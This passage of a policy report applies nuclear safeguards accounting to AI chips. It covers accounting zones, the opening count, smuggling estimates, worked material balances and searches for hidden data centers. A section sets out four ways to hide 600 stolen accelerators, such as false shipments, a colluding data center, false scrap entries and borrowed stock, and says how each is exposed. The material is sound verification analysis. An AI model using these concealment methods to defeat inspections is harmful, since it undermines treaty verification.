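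Operators would then propose zones, preferably starting from templates. One template could suit a data center with a single owner and another a shared building, so that negotiators would only have to discuss what is unusual about a site. The government should sign the attachment, because it can compel both a landlord and a tenant to follow it. A plausible attachment for each kind of site would contain the following:

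| Item | Packaging plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | Tested-die store; packaging and test; finished goods | Whole site, unless a cage needs its own zone |
| Flow points | Dies received and issued; packages finished, shipped and returned; rejects destroyed | Receiving dock; outgoing repairs; outgoing retirements |
| Inventory points | Good dies; rejected dies; work in process; failed packages; finished packages | Installed racks; spares store |
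| Unit of account | Dies until final test, then packages | Packages, by model |
| Records kept on site | Wafer maps; links between dies and packages | Position log; contents of each server |
| Reports | Transfers each month; a balance and stock list after each count | The same |
| Physical inventory | Date, cut-off hour and method of counting | The same, with a freeze on moves |
| Inspections | Notice period; number of rejects to retest | Notice period; number of servers to read |
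| Seals and cameras | Reject store and exits | Spares store and dock |
| Restricted information | Yields, which inspectors see only on site | Tenants' names and holdings |
| Changes to report in advance | New product, test site or store | New hall, dock or cage |

The last row matters because moving a boundary can mean moving equipment. Durst and colleagues warn that changes to nuclear areas affect where instruments, cameras and electronic seals go, so designers should be involved. If a data center starts using a new loading door, its only camera could still be pointing at the old, unused dock.

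The subdivision rule would be useful in shared buildings. If the attachment treats a building with three tenants as one zone, the national authority could still demand a balance for each cage, perhaps to enforce a limit on what each company may hold. But even if everything were recorded at the cage doors, the authority could not let the landlord stop counting at the dock, because the verifying body's balance would depend on that count.

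### The opening count

Under the model agreement, a state sends the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material that will come under safeguards. The report gives the stock on the last day of the month in which the agreement enters into force, and is due within 30 days of that date. Under these terms, Iran had to report its stock as of May 31, 1974, by June 30. The IAEA builds its inventory for the state from this report, and inspectors can visit to verify the report.

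Thirty days would be too short for a country with no chip registry. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a regime could ask the largest owners to report first. Smaller owners could have longer, but everyone should report their stock as of the same day, for the same reason that a physical inventory needs a cut-off.

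Errors in this first figure are especially serious because later balances don't correct them. Suppose a company owns 10,000 accelerators, hides 500 in an undeclared warehouse and reports 9,500. A year later, with no transfers in or out, inspectors count 9,500 at the declared site:

Inventory difference = (9,500 + 0 − 0) − 9,500 = 0

The difference between the book inventory and the count will be zero every year, because the 500 chips are missing from both. Someone who leaves chips out of the opening report has to fool inspectors only once, while someone who steals declared chips has to fool them at every later inventory. If the company moved the hidden chips to the declared site, the count there would exceed the books by 500.

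Reporting too many chips is also a risk. If a company with 10,000 chips declared 10,500, it could later use the 500 extra entries to account for smuggled chips. The opening report should list a package identifier for every accelerator, and inspectors should check the identifiers on a sample of chips soon afterward, before the company has time to find chips that match the extra entries.

Nuclear accounts have the same weakness, but inspectors can estimate how much plutonium a reactor has produced from its operating history, without relying on the state's report. The nearest equivalent for chips is the manufacturer's production record, if it is complete.

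A count confined to data centers would miss many chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were running by then, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. These rough scenarios imply that 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents were with server builders, in warehouses, in transit or waiting for installation. The opening report would have to cover all these zones and the transit account, as well as chips the makers had not yet sold.

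Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track all new production, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterward. This opening count is still a large task.

### How the 2025 draft agreement would find existing chips

The November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the scale of AI training under a coalition led by the United States and China. To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips as well as track new ones. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would combine supply-chain records, mandatory declarations, electricity data, public sources, whistleblower reports and challenge inspections (visits to sites that another country finds suspicious).

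The opening count would use sales records to establish how many chips to expect, owners' declarations to locate them, and inspections to check the declarations. Suppose, with invented figures, that sales records show a million accelerators delivered to buyers in one country. Owners declare 930,000 and prove that another 20,000 were destroyed. Investigators would then look for the remaining 50,000, starting with the last recorded buyer of each one.

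Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the draft, give two reasons for not simply tracking new chips and letting the old ones become a shrinking share of the total. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would reassure anyone, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

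The draft would allow groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed the limit. A group also exceeds it if its total memory is more than 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Seventeen of the older A100s, in the 80-gigabyte version, would be over the limit even though they have only about a third of the computing power of 16 H100s. An opening count built on this rule would have to include many old chips but could leave out small, scattered holdings.

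The drafters acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. They leave many details to annexes and treat their thresholds as guesses, and they compare this to how each country settles the details of nuclear inspections with the IAEA.

### How many chips have a known owner

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten reported that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to the company that owned them. They took the figures from Epoch AI's data on chip ownership:

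| Owner | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Others, including unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Google held the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, or roughly 25 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also puts the Chinese share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, which matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million.

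The number of physical chips could be quite different. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. In one quarter, this one supplier shipped about a tenth of the computing power of the entire stock at the end of 2025, so the 20.2 million figure is already well out of date.

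"Traced" also overstates the method, because Epoch AI estimated who owns the 15.7 million chips without following individual chips to their owners. It starts with estimates of total chip sales and divides them up using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and spending figures. For example, analysts attributed about 19 percent of NVIDIA's revenue through 2024 to Microsoft. Data center products made up about 88 percent of NVIDIA's revenue, so Epoch assigns Microsoft about 21 percent of data center sales and estimates its chips from that share. It then runs simulations to account for uncertainty in the inputs.

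Epoch AI's method is a sensible way to find out who controls most computing power, but it would not give inspectors a list of chips. Epoch AI defines ownership informally and does not estimate which country the chips are in. It generally counts a chip once the vendor records the sale, when the chip may still be with a server assembler.

An accounting zone needs a location, and much less is known about where the chips are than about who owns them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch had identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents, though it was looking only for large sites. Owners were easier to find, since the five largest account for about 14 million of the 15.7 million.

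Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that much of the remaining 4.5 million could probably be traced too, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They give no calculation, but the claim is plausible because the "other" group includes sizable cloud companies and national laboratories that must know what they own. However, in April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had inflated this group by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

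Even if the figure is right, the opening count would leave out a million H100-equivalents, far more than Baker's threshold for a serious violation.

### Chips that smugglers have already moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate of smuggled chips. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 466,000 physical chips, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

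Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and press reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and got about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers by the volume each might sell and added chips that bypass dealers, which gave about 700,000.

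The two results are close, but both ranges are wide. Most of the uncertainty in the diversion estimate comes from the detection rate, which Epoch says could be from 10 to 80 percent.

Most smuggled chips began as ordinary sales, so they are probably already counted in the 20.2 million, mainly among the "others", and should not be added again. At the central estimate, they would make up about two-thirds of the million chips left over. At the upper end, they would exceed a million, so an opening count could miss more than a million chips.

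Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. When NVIDIA cataloged the company's equipment across its sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. In a safeguards material balance, this would be an inventory difference of about 50,000. Some of the equipment may have been in storage or on its way to a site, so the difference does not prove smuggling.

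Customs records show a similar gap between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is a kind of shipper/receiver difference, measured in money instead of chips. Epoch considers it consistent with large-scale smuggling, but customs figures cannot show which chips moved.

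If China joined an accounting agreement, it would have to persuade the holders of smuggled chips to declare them. Selling these chips is not illegal in China, so the holders might declare them if they could keep them, but they would have good reason not to if the United States insisted on confiscation. An amnesty would produce a better opening count, but it would reward people who broke US export law, and the United States might refuse to accept one.

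### Whether the nuclear model suits chips

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who write about technology and security policy, object that nuclear safeguards are a poor model for AI. Chips are mostly privately owned and widely traded, and newer versions soon make them obsolete, which doesn't happen to uranium. Governments have licensed nuclear plants for decades and know where they are, whereas a reseller can buy servers and be out of business a year later.

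Governments could borrow individual accounting tools without copying the IAEA. Krawec's study takes this approach, considering 24 IAEA tools separately. Without a new international body, a national regulator could require a yearly count with a fixed cut-off, two governments could agree to compare export and import records, and a chipmaker could require matching delivery reports in its sales contracts.

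The reply works best against the point about trade, because matching records at each handover and putting small resellers in a shared zone are ways to follow goods that change hands often, whether or not those goods are nuclear.

As chips age, they may become less valuable to their owners but more useful for breaking an agreement. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a million hidden H100-equivalents would fall from 5 percent of the stock to less than 2 percent in a year. However, the draft superintelligence agreement cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a million hidden H100-equivalents could do what would have taken nine million at the start.

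Private ownership is the hardest point to answer, but it is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a few companies own most of the chips and safeguards already apply to private nuclear operators through their governments. Still, each tool borrowed from nuclear safeguards works only if someone can make owners report and let inspectors in. A government can do that at home, and a manufacturer can do it with customers who want more chips. Neither can force a company in an uncooperative country to reveal the chips it already has, which the opening count must include.

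The reply therefore shows that the accounting methods can work for chips, but it leaves open whether enough governments would agree to use them and whether rivals would believe each other's figures without a body they both trusted.

### Protecting commercial information

The nuclear model agreement requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets and to ask only for the information it needs. If a state considers some design information especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises. The state then doesn't have to send the IAEA a copy, but it must keep the documents available for later examination. A fab could likewise show its detailed floor plan on site and send the verifying body only a simple diagram of the zones and measurement points.

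The opening count raises a different problem because it would reveal who bought how many chips and from whom. Companies guard these figures much as fabs guard their yields. Epoch AI notes that companies rarely disclose their NVIDIA purchases.

Sellers and buyers could let the verifying body match their records without showing it the chip identifiers. Each would run its identifiers through a hash function and submit only the resulting hashes. A hash that appeared on the seller's list but not on any buyer's would prompt an inquiry. Because identifiers follow a pattern, though, a computer could soon hash every possible one, even if there were ten billion, and see which ones matched. To prevent this, the companies would need to include a secret key in the calculation and keep it from the verifying body.

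This would protect the identifiers but not the number of chips each company holds, since anyone with a company's list could count the entries. The verifying body would need those counts to draw up balances, so it would have to restrict who saw them. Publishing only national totals would help hide each company's count in the United States, where many companies own chips, but in a country with one large data center, the national total would be the count for that center's owner.

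## Closing the balances and finding where chips went missing

Once the zones and the opening count are settled, the verifying body can draw up balances. The example below uses invented figures for one country over one year. The unit is the package, and every zone counts its stock on December 31. Nothing is in transit when the year begins or ends, and the country neither imports nor exports accelerators. To keep the table short, each account combines all sites of one kind, so "distributors" means every distributor's warehouse in the country.

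### One year in five accounts

Packaging plants make 100,000 accelerators and ship 98,000 of them to server builders. The builders send 56,000 straight to data centers, 40,000 to distributors and 1,000 faulty ones to repair depots. Distributors ship 41,000 to data centers. The data centers destroy 4,000, send 6,000 to the depots for repair and get 5,000 back. The depots scrap 1,500.

| Account | Opening count | Made or received | Sent on | Destroyed | Book inventory | Closing count | Difference |
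|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging plants | 5,000 | 100,000 | 98,000 | 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0 |
| Server builders | 8,000 | 98,000 | 97,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Distributors | 3,000 | 40,000 | 41,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Data centers | 300,000 | 102,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 392,000 | 392,000 | 0 |
| Repair depots | 500 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Whole country | 316,500 | 100,000 | 0 | 5,500 | 411,000 | 410,400 | 600 |

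The last row shows the balance if the country kept only one account. Transfers between holders cancel out, leaving 316,500 + 100,000 − 5,500 = 411,000 accelerators on the books. The counts total 410,400. Investigators with only this account would know that 600 accelerators, or about 0.15 percent of the stock, were missing, but not where they went missing. They would probably start with the data centers, which hold 95 percent of the country's accelerators, although the loss occurred elsewhere.

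With five accounts, four close and the distributors' account is short by 600 accelerators. That is 30 percent of the 2,000 the distributors should have, which would be hard to dismiss as a clerical error.

The investigators next compare the identifiers in the books with those from the count. The books list 2,000 packages and only 1,400 were counted, so the comparison identifies the 600 that are missing, and the books give the date, sender and seal number of each delivery. If all 600 arrived in one delivery of 75 servers in August, someone may have stolen the servers from the warehouse afterward, or the builder may have sent empty boxes, so the investigators would need to question both companies.

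The investigators also need to keep the list of missing identifiers from year to year. The next balance starts from the closing count of 1,400, so it will leave out the 600 missing accelerators and could show no loss even if the theft is still unsolved. The IAEA adds up an area's inventory differences over several periods so that old losses still count. For chips, a permanent list would be more useful than a running total, because a missing accelerator might turn up at a repair depot years later and could be identified from the list.

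### Four ways to hide the same loss

A thief at a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk may not have to falsify anything. The thief can leave the shortage in the accounts and hope that measurement uncertainty will mask it, which the IAEA glossary calls "diversion into MUF". This is a poor way to steal accelerators, because people can count them exactly. Anyone who takes 600 accelerators from the distributors and wants to avoid an investigation has to falsify a record or a count.

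The table shows the same year under four such deceptions, all adapted from the glossary's list of concealment methods. In each case the 600 accelerators are gone, and the country really has 410,400.

| Deception | Distributors: book / count | Country: book / count | Accounts that still close | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 / 1,400 | 411,000 / 410,400 | The other four | The distributors' count |
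| Shipments that nobody received | 1,400 / 1,400 | 411,000 / 410,400 | All five, but not the national one | Matching shipments with receipts |
| A colluding data center | 1,400 / 1,400 | 411,000 / 411,000 | All five and the national one | Reading the identities of a sample |
| False scrap entries | 1,400 / 1,400 | 410,400 / 410,400 | All five and the national one | Demanding evidence of destruction |
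| Borrowed accelerators | 2,000 / 2,000 | 411,000 / 411,000 | All five and the national one | Counting on the same day and comparing lists |

The false shipments are the easiest to arrange, since one manager can record 41,600 accelerators as shipped instead of 41,000. The distributors' book inventory then falls to 1,400, which matches the count. But no data center confirms the extra 600, so they stay in the transit account and become overdue. The national account also remains 600 short, because domestic shipments don't affect it. This is a good reason to keep a national total even when every zone has its own account.

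The IAEA matches shipments of nuclear material with receipts in the same way and sends states a statement of the results twice a year. Chip accounts would need faster matching, since a theft could otherwise go unnoticed for half a year. The verifying body would also have to confirm that any chips in transit on the day of the count later arrived. Otherwise, a manager who recorded the false shipment on December 29 could truthfully say on December 31 that it was not yet overdue, then replace it with another false shipment in January.

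A colluding data center hides the theft by confirming delivery of the missing accelerators. It records 97,600 new accelerators instead of 97,000, which raises the data centers' book inventory to 392,600. To match that figure, it installs 75 servers containing dummies or scrap labeled with the missing accelerators' serial numbers. The shipments now match the receipts, and every account closes.

Inspectors can find the substitutes only by checking what is inside the servers. The IAEA calculates how many items to check from the formula

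n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D the number of false ones and β the chance of missing all of them. The data centers appear to have 49,075 servers with eight accelerators each, of which 75 are false. For a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one of the 75, inspectors would have to read the accelerators in 1,484 servers. The IAEA also uses lower levels of 50 and 20 percent, which would take 452 and 146 servers.

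These figures assume that inspectors always recognize a substitute. If the reader detected only half of the false servers it checked, the chance of success with 1,484 servers would fall from 90 to about 68 percent. Cheating is also harder to detect when the substitutes are concentrated in fewer servers. If the data center instead put one dummy accelerator in each of 600 servers, inspectors would need to read only 188 servers for the same 90 percent chance, provided they read all eight accelerators in each.

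Inspectors need far fewer readings if they know where to look. If all 75 false servers are at one site with 2,500 servers, reading 76 of the site's servers gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false one. Checking every site this thoroughly would take about as many readings as the national sample. A tip from a whistleblower, or a cluster of accelerators that do not respond to remote checks, could therefore save inspectors most of the work.

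False scrap entries look even better on paper. If a distributor falsely writes off 600 accelerators as destroyed by water damage, the national book inventory falls along with the distributors'. The glossary's term for such entries is "MUF tuners", inventory changes that someone can use to adjust the difference to a chosen value if nobody verifies them. False yield reports at a fab have the same effect earlier in the supply chain.

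Unusual scrap rates are a weak clue. The depots in the example scrap 1,500 of the 7,000 accelerators they receive, or 21 percent. Sending the 600 accelerators through a depot's books would raise this to 2,100 of 7,600, or 28 percent, but a bad batch of memory could cause the same increase. Requiring the same evidence of destruction from distributors as from repair depots works better. Until an inspector had recorded that evidence, the distributors would still have 2,000 accelerators on their books and would have to show the damaged ones.

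Borrowing can work without false entries if stocks are counted on different days. Suppose the server builders count their stock on December 20 and the distributors count theirs on December 31. After the builders have shown all 9,000 of their accelerators, a truck takes 75 boxed servers, holding 600 of these accelerators, to the distributors, who then show 2,000. Nothing else moves between the two counts, and the truck returns in January. The counts add up to 411,000 because inspectors have counted the 600 accelerators twice.

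This kind of borrowing is easier to detect with chips than with most nuclear material, because the same 600 identifiers would appear on both stock lists and a computer could find them in seconds. To avoid that, the borrower would have to put false labels on the servers for the day, which reading a sample would expose. Counting at every site on the same day prevents borrowing altogether. If there are too few inspectors for that, they could rely on random inspections or make simultaneous visits to sites that stock the same model, much as the IAEA does with plants that use the same kind of fuel.

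The verifying body can match shipments with receipts and compare stock lists for every accelerator, because both are desk work. Inspectors have to be on site to read chip identities and watch chips being destroyed, so collusion by a data center is the most expensive of the four deceptions to detect. It is also riskier for the cheats, because people at two companies have to keep the secret.

### Choosing the size of a zone

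The five accounts narrowed the search from the whole country to the distributors. Smaller zones would narrow it further but would require more paperwork and disclosure. The comparison below counts one entry each time a package enters or leaves an account. Real reports would group packages into consignments, so only the proportions matter. For site-level zones, the comparison assumes 70 sites and 20,000 accelerators moving between sites of the same kind. For rack-level zones, it assumes technicians move servers as often as in the earlier data center example.

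| Zones | Where the loss appears | Entries per year | What the verifying body learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the country | Somewhere in the country | 105,500 | National output, destruction and stock |
| One for each kind of holder | Among the distributors | 599,500 | Sales and stock at each stage |
| One for each site | At one warehouse | 639,500 | Each site's deliveries and stock |
| One for each site, and for each rack in data centers | At one warehouse | About 1,455,000 | How operators arrange their machines |

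Going from five accounts to 70 adds few entries, because most accelerators move from one kind of holder to another and the reports already include those moves. The main drawbacks are having to draw up 65 more balances and disclosing individual companies' business. Rack zones more than double the number of entries and do not help locate this loss.

The IAEA's agreements require the size of an area to be related to how accurately its balance can be established. Size matters less for items than for powder, since a count of 392,000 accelerators can in principle reveal one missing chip, but larger counts contain more mistakes. If staff overlook one accelerator in 2,000, the data centers' count will be about 196 too low and the distributors' count about one too low. A theft of 100 accelerators would be obvious at the distributors but could pass for the usual error at the data centers. Separate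 accounts for each data center would make a theft there easier to detect.

In fuel plants, boundaries belong where material already comes to rest in a countable form. For chips, a different person should also be answerable for them on the other side of the boundary. The loading dock between a builder and a distributor meets both conditions, but the gap between two racks belonging to the same operator doesn't, because the same operator is answerable on both sides.

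In doubtful cases, the verifying body can compare the cost of the extra accounts with what they save in investigations. Suppose the country has 20 distributors' warehouses in one account, and recounting a warehouse costs $20,000. After a shortage, investigators would have to recount all 20 at once so that nobody could move stock between them, which would cost $400,000. With separate accounts, they would recount one warehouse and save $380,000. If there is a 30 percent chance of such a shortage each year, the expected saving is $114,000. Nineteen extra accounts at $5,000 each would cost $95,000, so they would be worth having. If the chance were 20 percent, the expected saving would be $76,000, less than the extra accounts would cost. The calculation leaves out deterrence, which favors more boundaries, and the burden on companies of disclosing their sales, which favors fewer.

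The rule also depends on how small a loss matters. The IAEA plans inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A chip agreement would need a similar figure. Six hundred accelerators are far below the 10,000 that Baker's 2023 sketch treated as the low end of a serious violation, but if they were H100s, they would be more than 37 times the limit of 16 in the draft superintelligence agreement. A stricter limit strengthens the case for a separate account at every site.

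### Sites that nobody declared

All of these checks start from a declared stock. Suppose an undeclared packaging plant made 20,000 accelerators from undeclared dies and sent them to an undeclared data center. The figures in the five accounts would not change, so every balance that closed before would still close. Chips left out of the opening count could also go missing without showing up as a loss, because they were never recorded.

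The accounts do help if a hidden data center depends on declared chips. Someone then has to take the chips from a zone, which leaves a shortage or requires one of the deceptions above. A hidden fab could supply undeclared chips instead, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to hold for the next few years. If less advanced chips became enough for a violation, a hidden fab would be more feasible, but they argue it would still be easier to find than a hidden data center.

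Hidden data centers are therefore the more immediate problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A small site needs less cooling equipment, the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings, and employs fewer people who might talk. If the 600 missing accelerators were H100s, they would need less than 1 megawatt, including cooling and other equipment, so a satellite search would probably not find them.

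### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In Iraq, nuclear inspectors learned the limits of relying on declared accounts. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium, much of it at sites Iraq had never declared. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research center that inspectors had been visiting for years, in buildings that their routine inspections did not cover.

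Under the old rules, the IAEA could request a special inspection at another location if a state's information was inadequate, but it first had to consult the state and have a reason to look there. Routine inspectors had little opportunity to find such a reason themselves because they went only to the agreed strategic points.

The IAEA glossary traces the reforms of the 1990s to discoveries of undeclared material and activities in "some States", without naming Iraq. In 1993 the IAEA began a project called Programme 93+2 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures fitted within its existing powers, and those that needed further consent from states became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

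A state that accepts an additional protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors what the IAEA calls complementary access. The terms depend on the place:

- At a declared nuclear site, inspectors can ask to see any building in order to check for undeclared material. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection.
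- At many other places, they can ask for access to resolve a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it.
- If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way, for example by letting inspectors visit a neighboring location.

The IAEA is not allowed to use these rights to verify every declaration "mechanistically or systematically". A state can also ask for managed access, which lets it protect commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still do their work.

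A chip agreement could adopt much of this. States would report purchases of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, as well as new power connections large enough for a data center. The 100,000 accelerators in the example needed 800,000 memory stacks, at eight each. If the memory makers reported delivering 900,000, inspectors could ask to see the other 100,000, which would be enough for another 12,500 accelerators. The two-hour rule would suit large data centers, where an operator might hide machines in a room missing from the declared floor plan. A day's notice is probably too short to remove 10,000 accelerators from a building, but it might be long enough to remove 600.

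Nuclear inspectors can also find traces of material that has been removed. Handling uranium leaves tiny particles on surfaces, and laboratories can measure the isotopes in a single particle that inspectors pick up by wiping a wall with a cloth. Accelerators would leave no comparable trace in a room after the operator removed them.

### How to search for hidden data centers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes several ways to deal with undeclared sites. It is about violations that need thousands of high-end chips for months. As in the Iraqi case, the machines could be hidden inside a known data center or at a hidden site elsewhere. The paper also considers large collections of chips spread over many small sites.

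One paper proposes checking the locations and owners of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. This is close to what accounting zones would do, and it works by keeping chips out of hidden sites, not by finding the sites. According to the paper, chips already in circulation would be a challenge.

Another proposal is to make stolen chips useless. A "compliance-locked" chip or server would not run prohibited work. For example, it might require a license that the verifier renews periodically, so the 600 missing accelerators would stop working when their licenses ran out. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips are strong enough, and there could be millions of insecure chips to replace. The verifier would also have to find the fabs first, because a hidden fab could make chips without the lock. Governments may object too, because whoever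 controls the licenses could shut down a rival's data centers. The paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

The remaining proposals depend on people. Whistleblower programs could offer anonymity and rewards, and let employees see in confidence what their employer had declared. A warehouse worker might then notice that the company had reported 600 shipments that never left the building. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies could search without the suspected country's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them.

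These methods need little new technology, so governments could start using them soon. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about the violation. By the paper's count, 287 people are named as contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 model and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project on that scale would be hard to hide, although automation could reduce the number of people needed. Stealing 600 accelerators from a warehouse might take only a handful of people. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to reveal a large hidden data center than a small theft, which chip counts are better suited to finding.

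The paper treats satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them by building underwater or dividing the chips among many small sites. But evasion can create other risks. For example, few companies know how to build an underwater data center, and any of their employees could report the project.

Baker and colleagues also point out that a cheating state will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, which affects how much it is worth spending on accurate accounts. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a theft from a declared zone but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data center stocked with undeclared chips. Adding boundaries to raise the first figure to 95 percent would not deter a state that could use the second route. The verifying body would do better to spend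 the money searching for hidden sites. Better accounts would still hinder a state that combined the two routes, for example by stocking a hidden data center partly with old undeclared chips and partly with chips stolen in small numbers from many warehouses.
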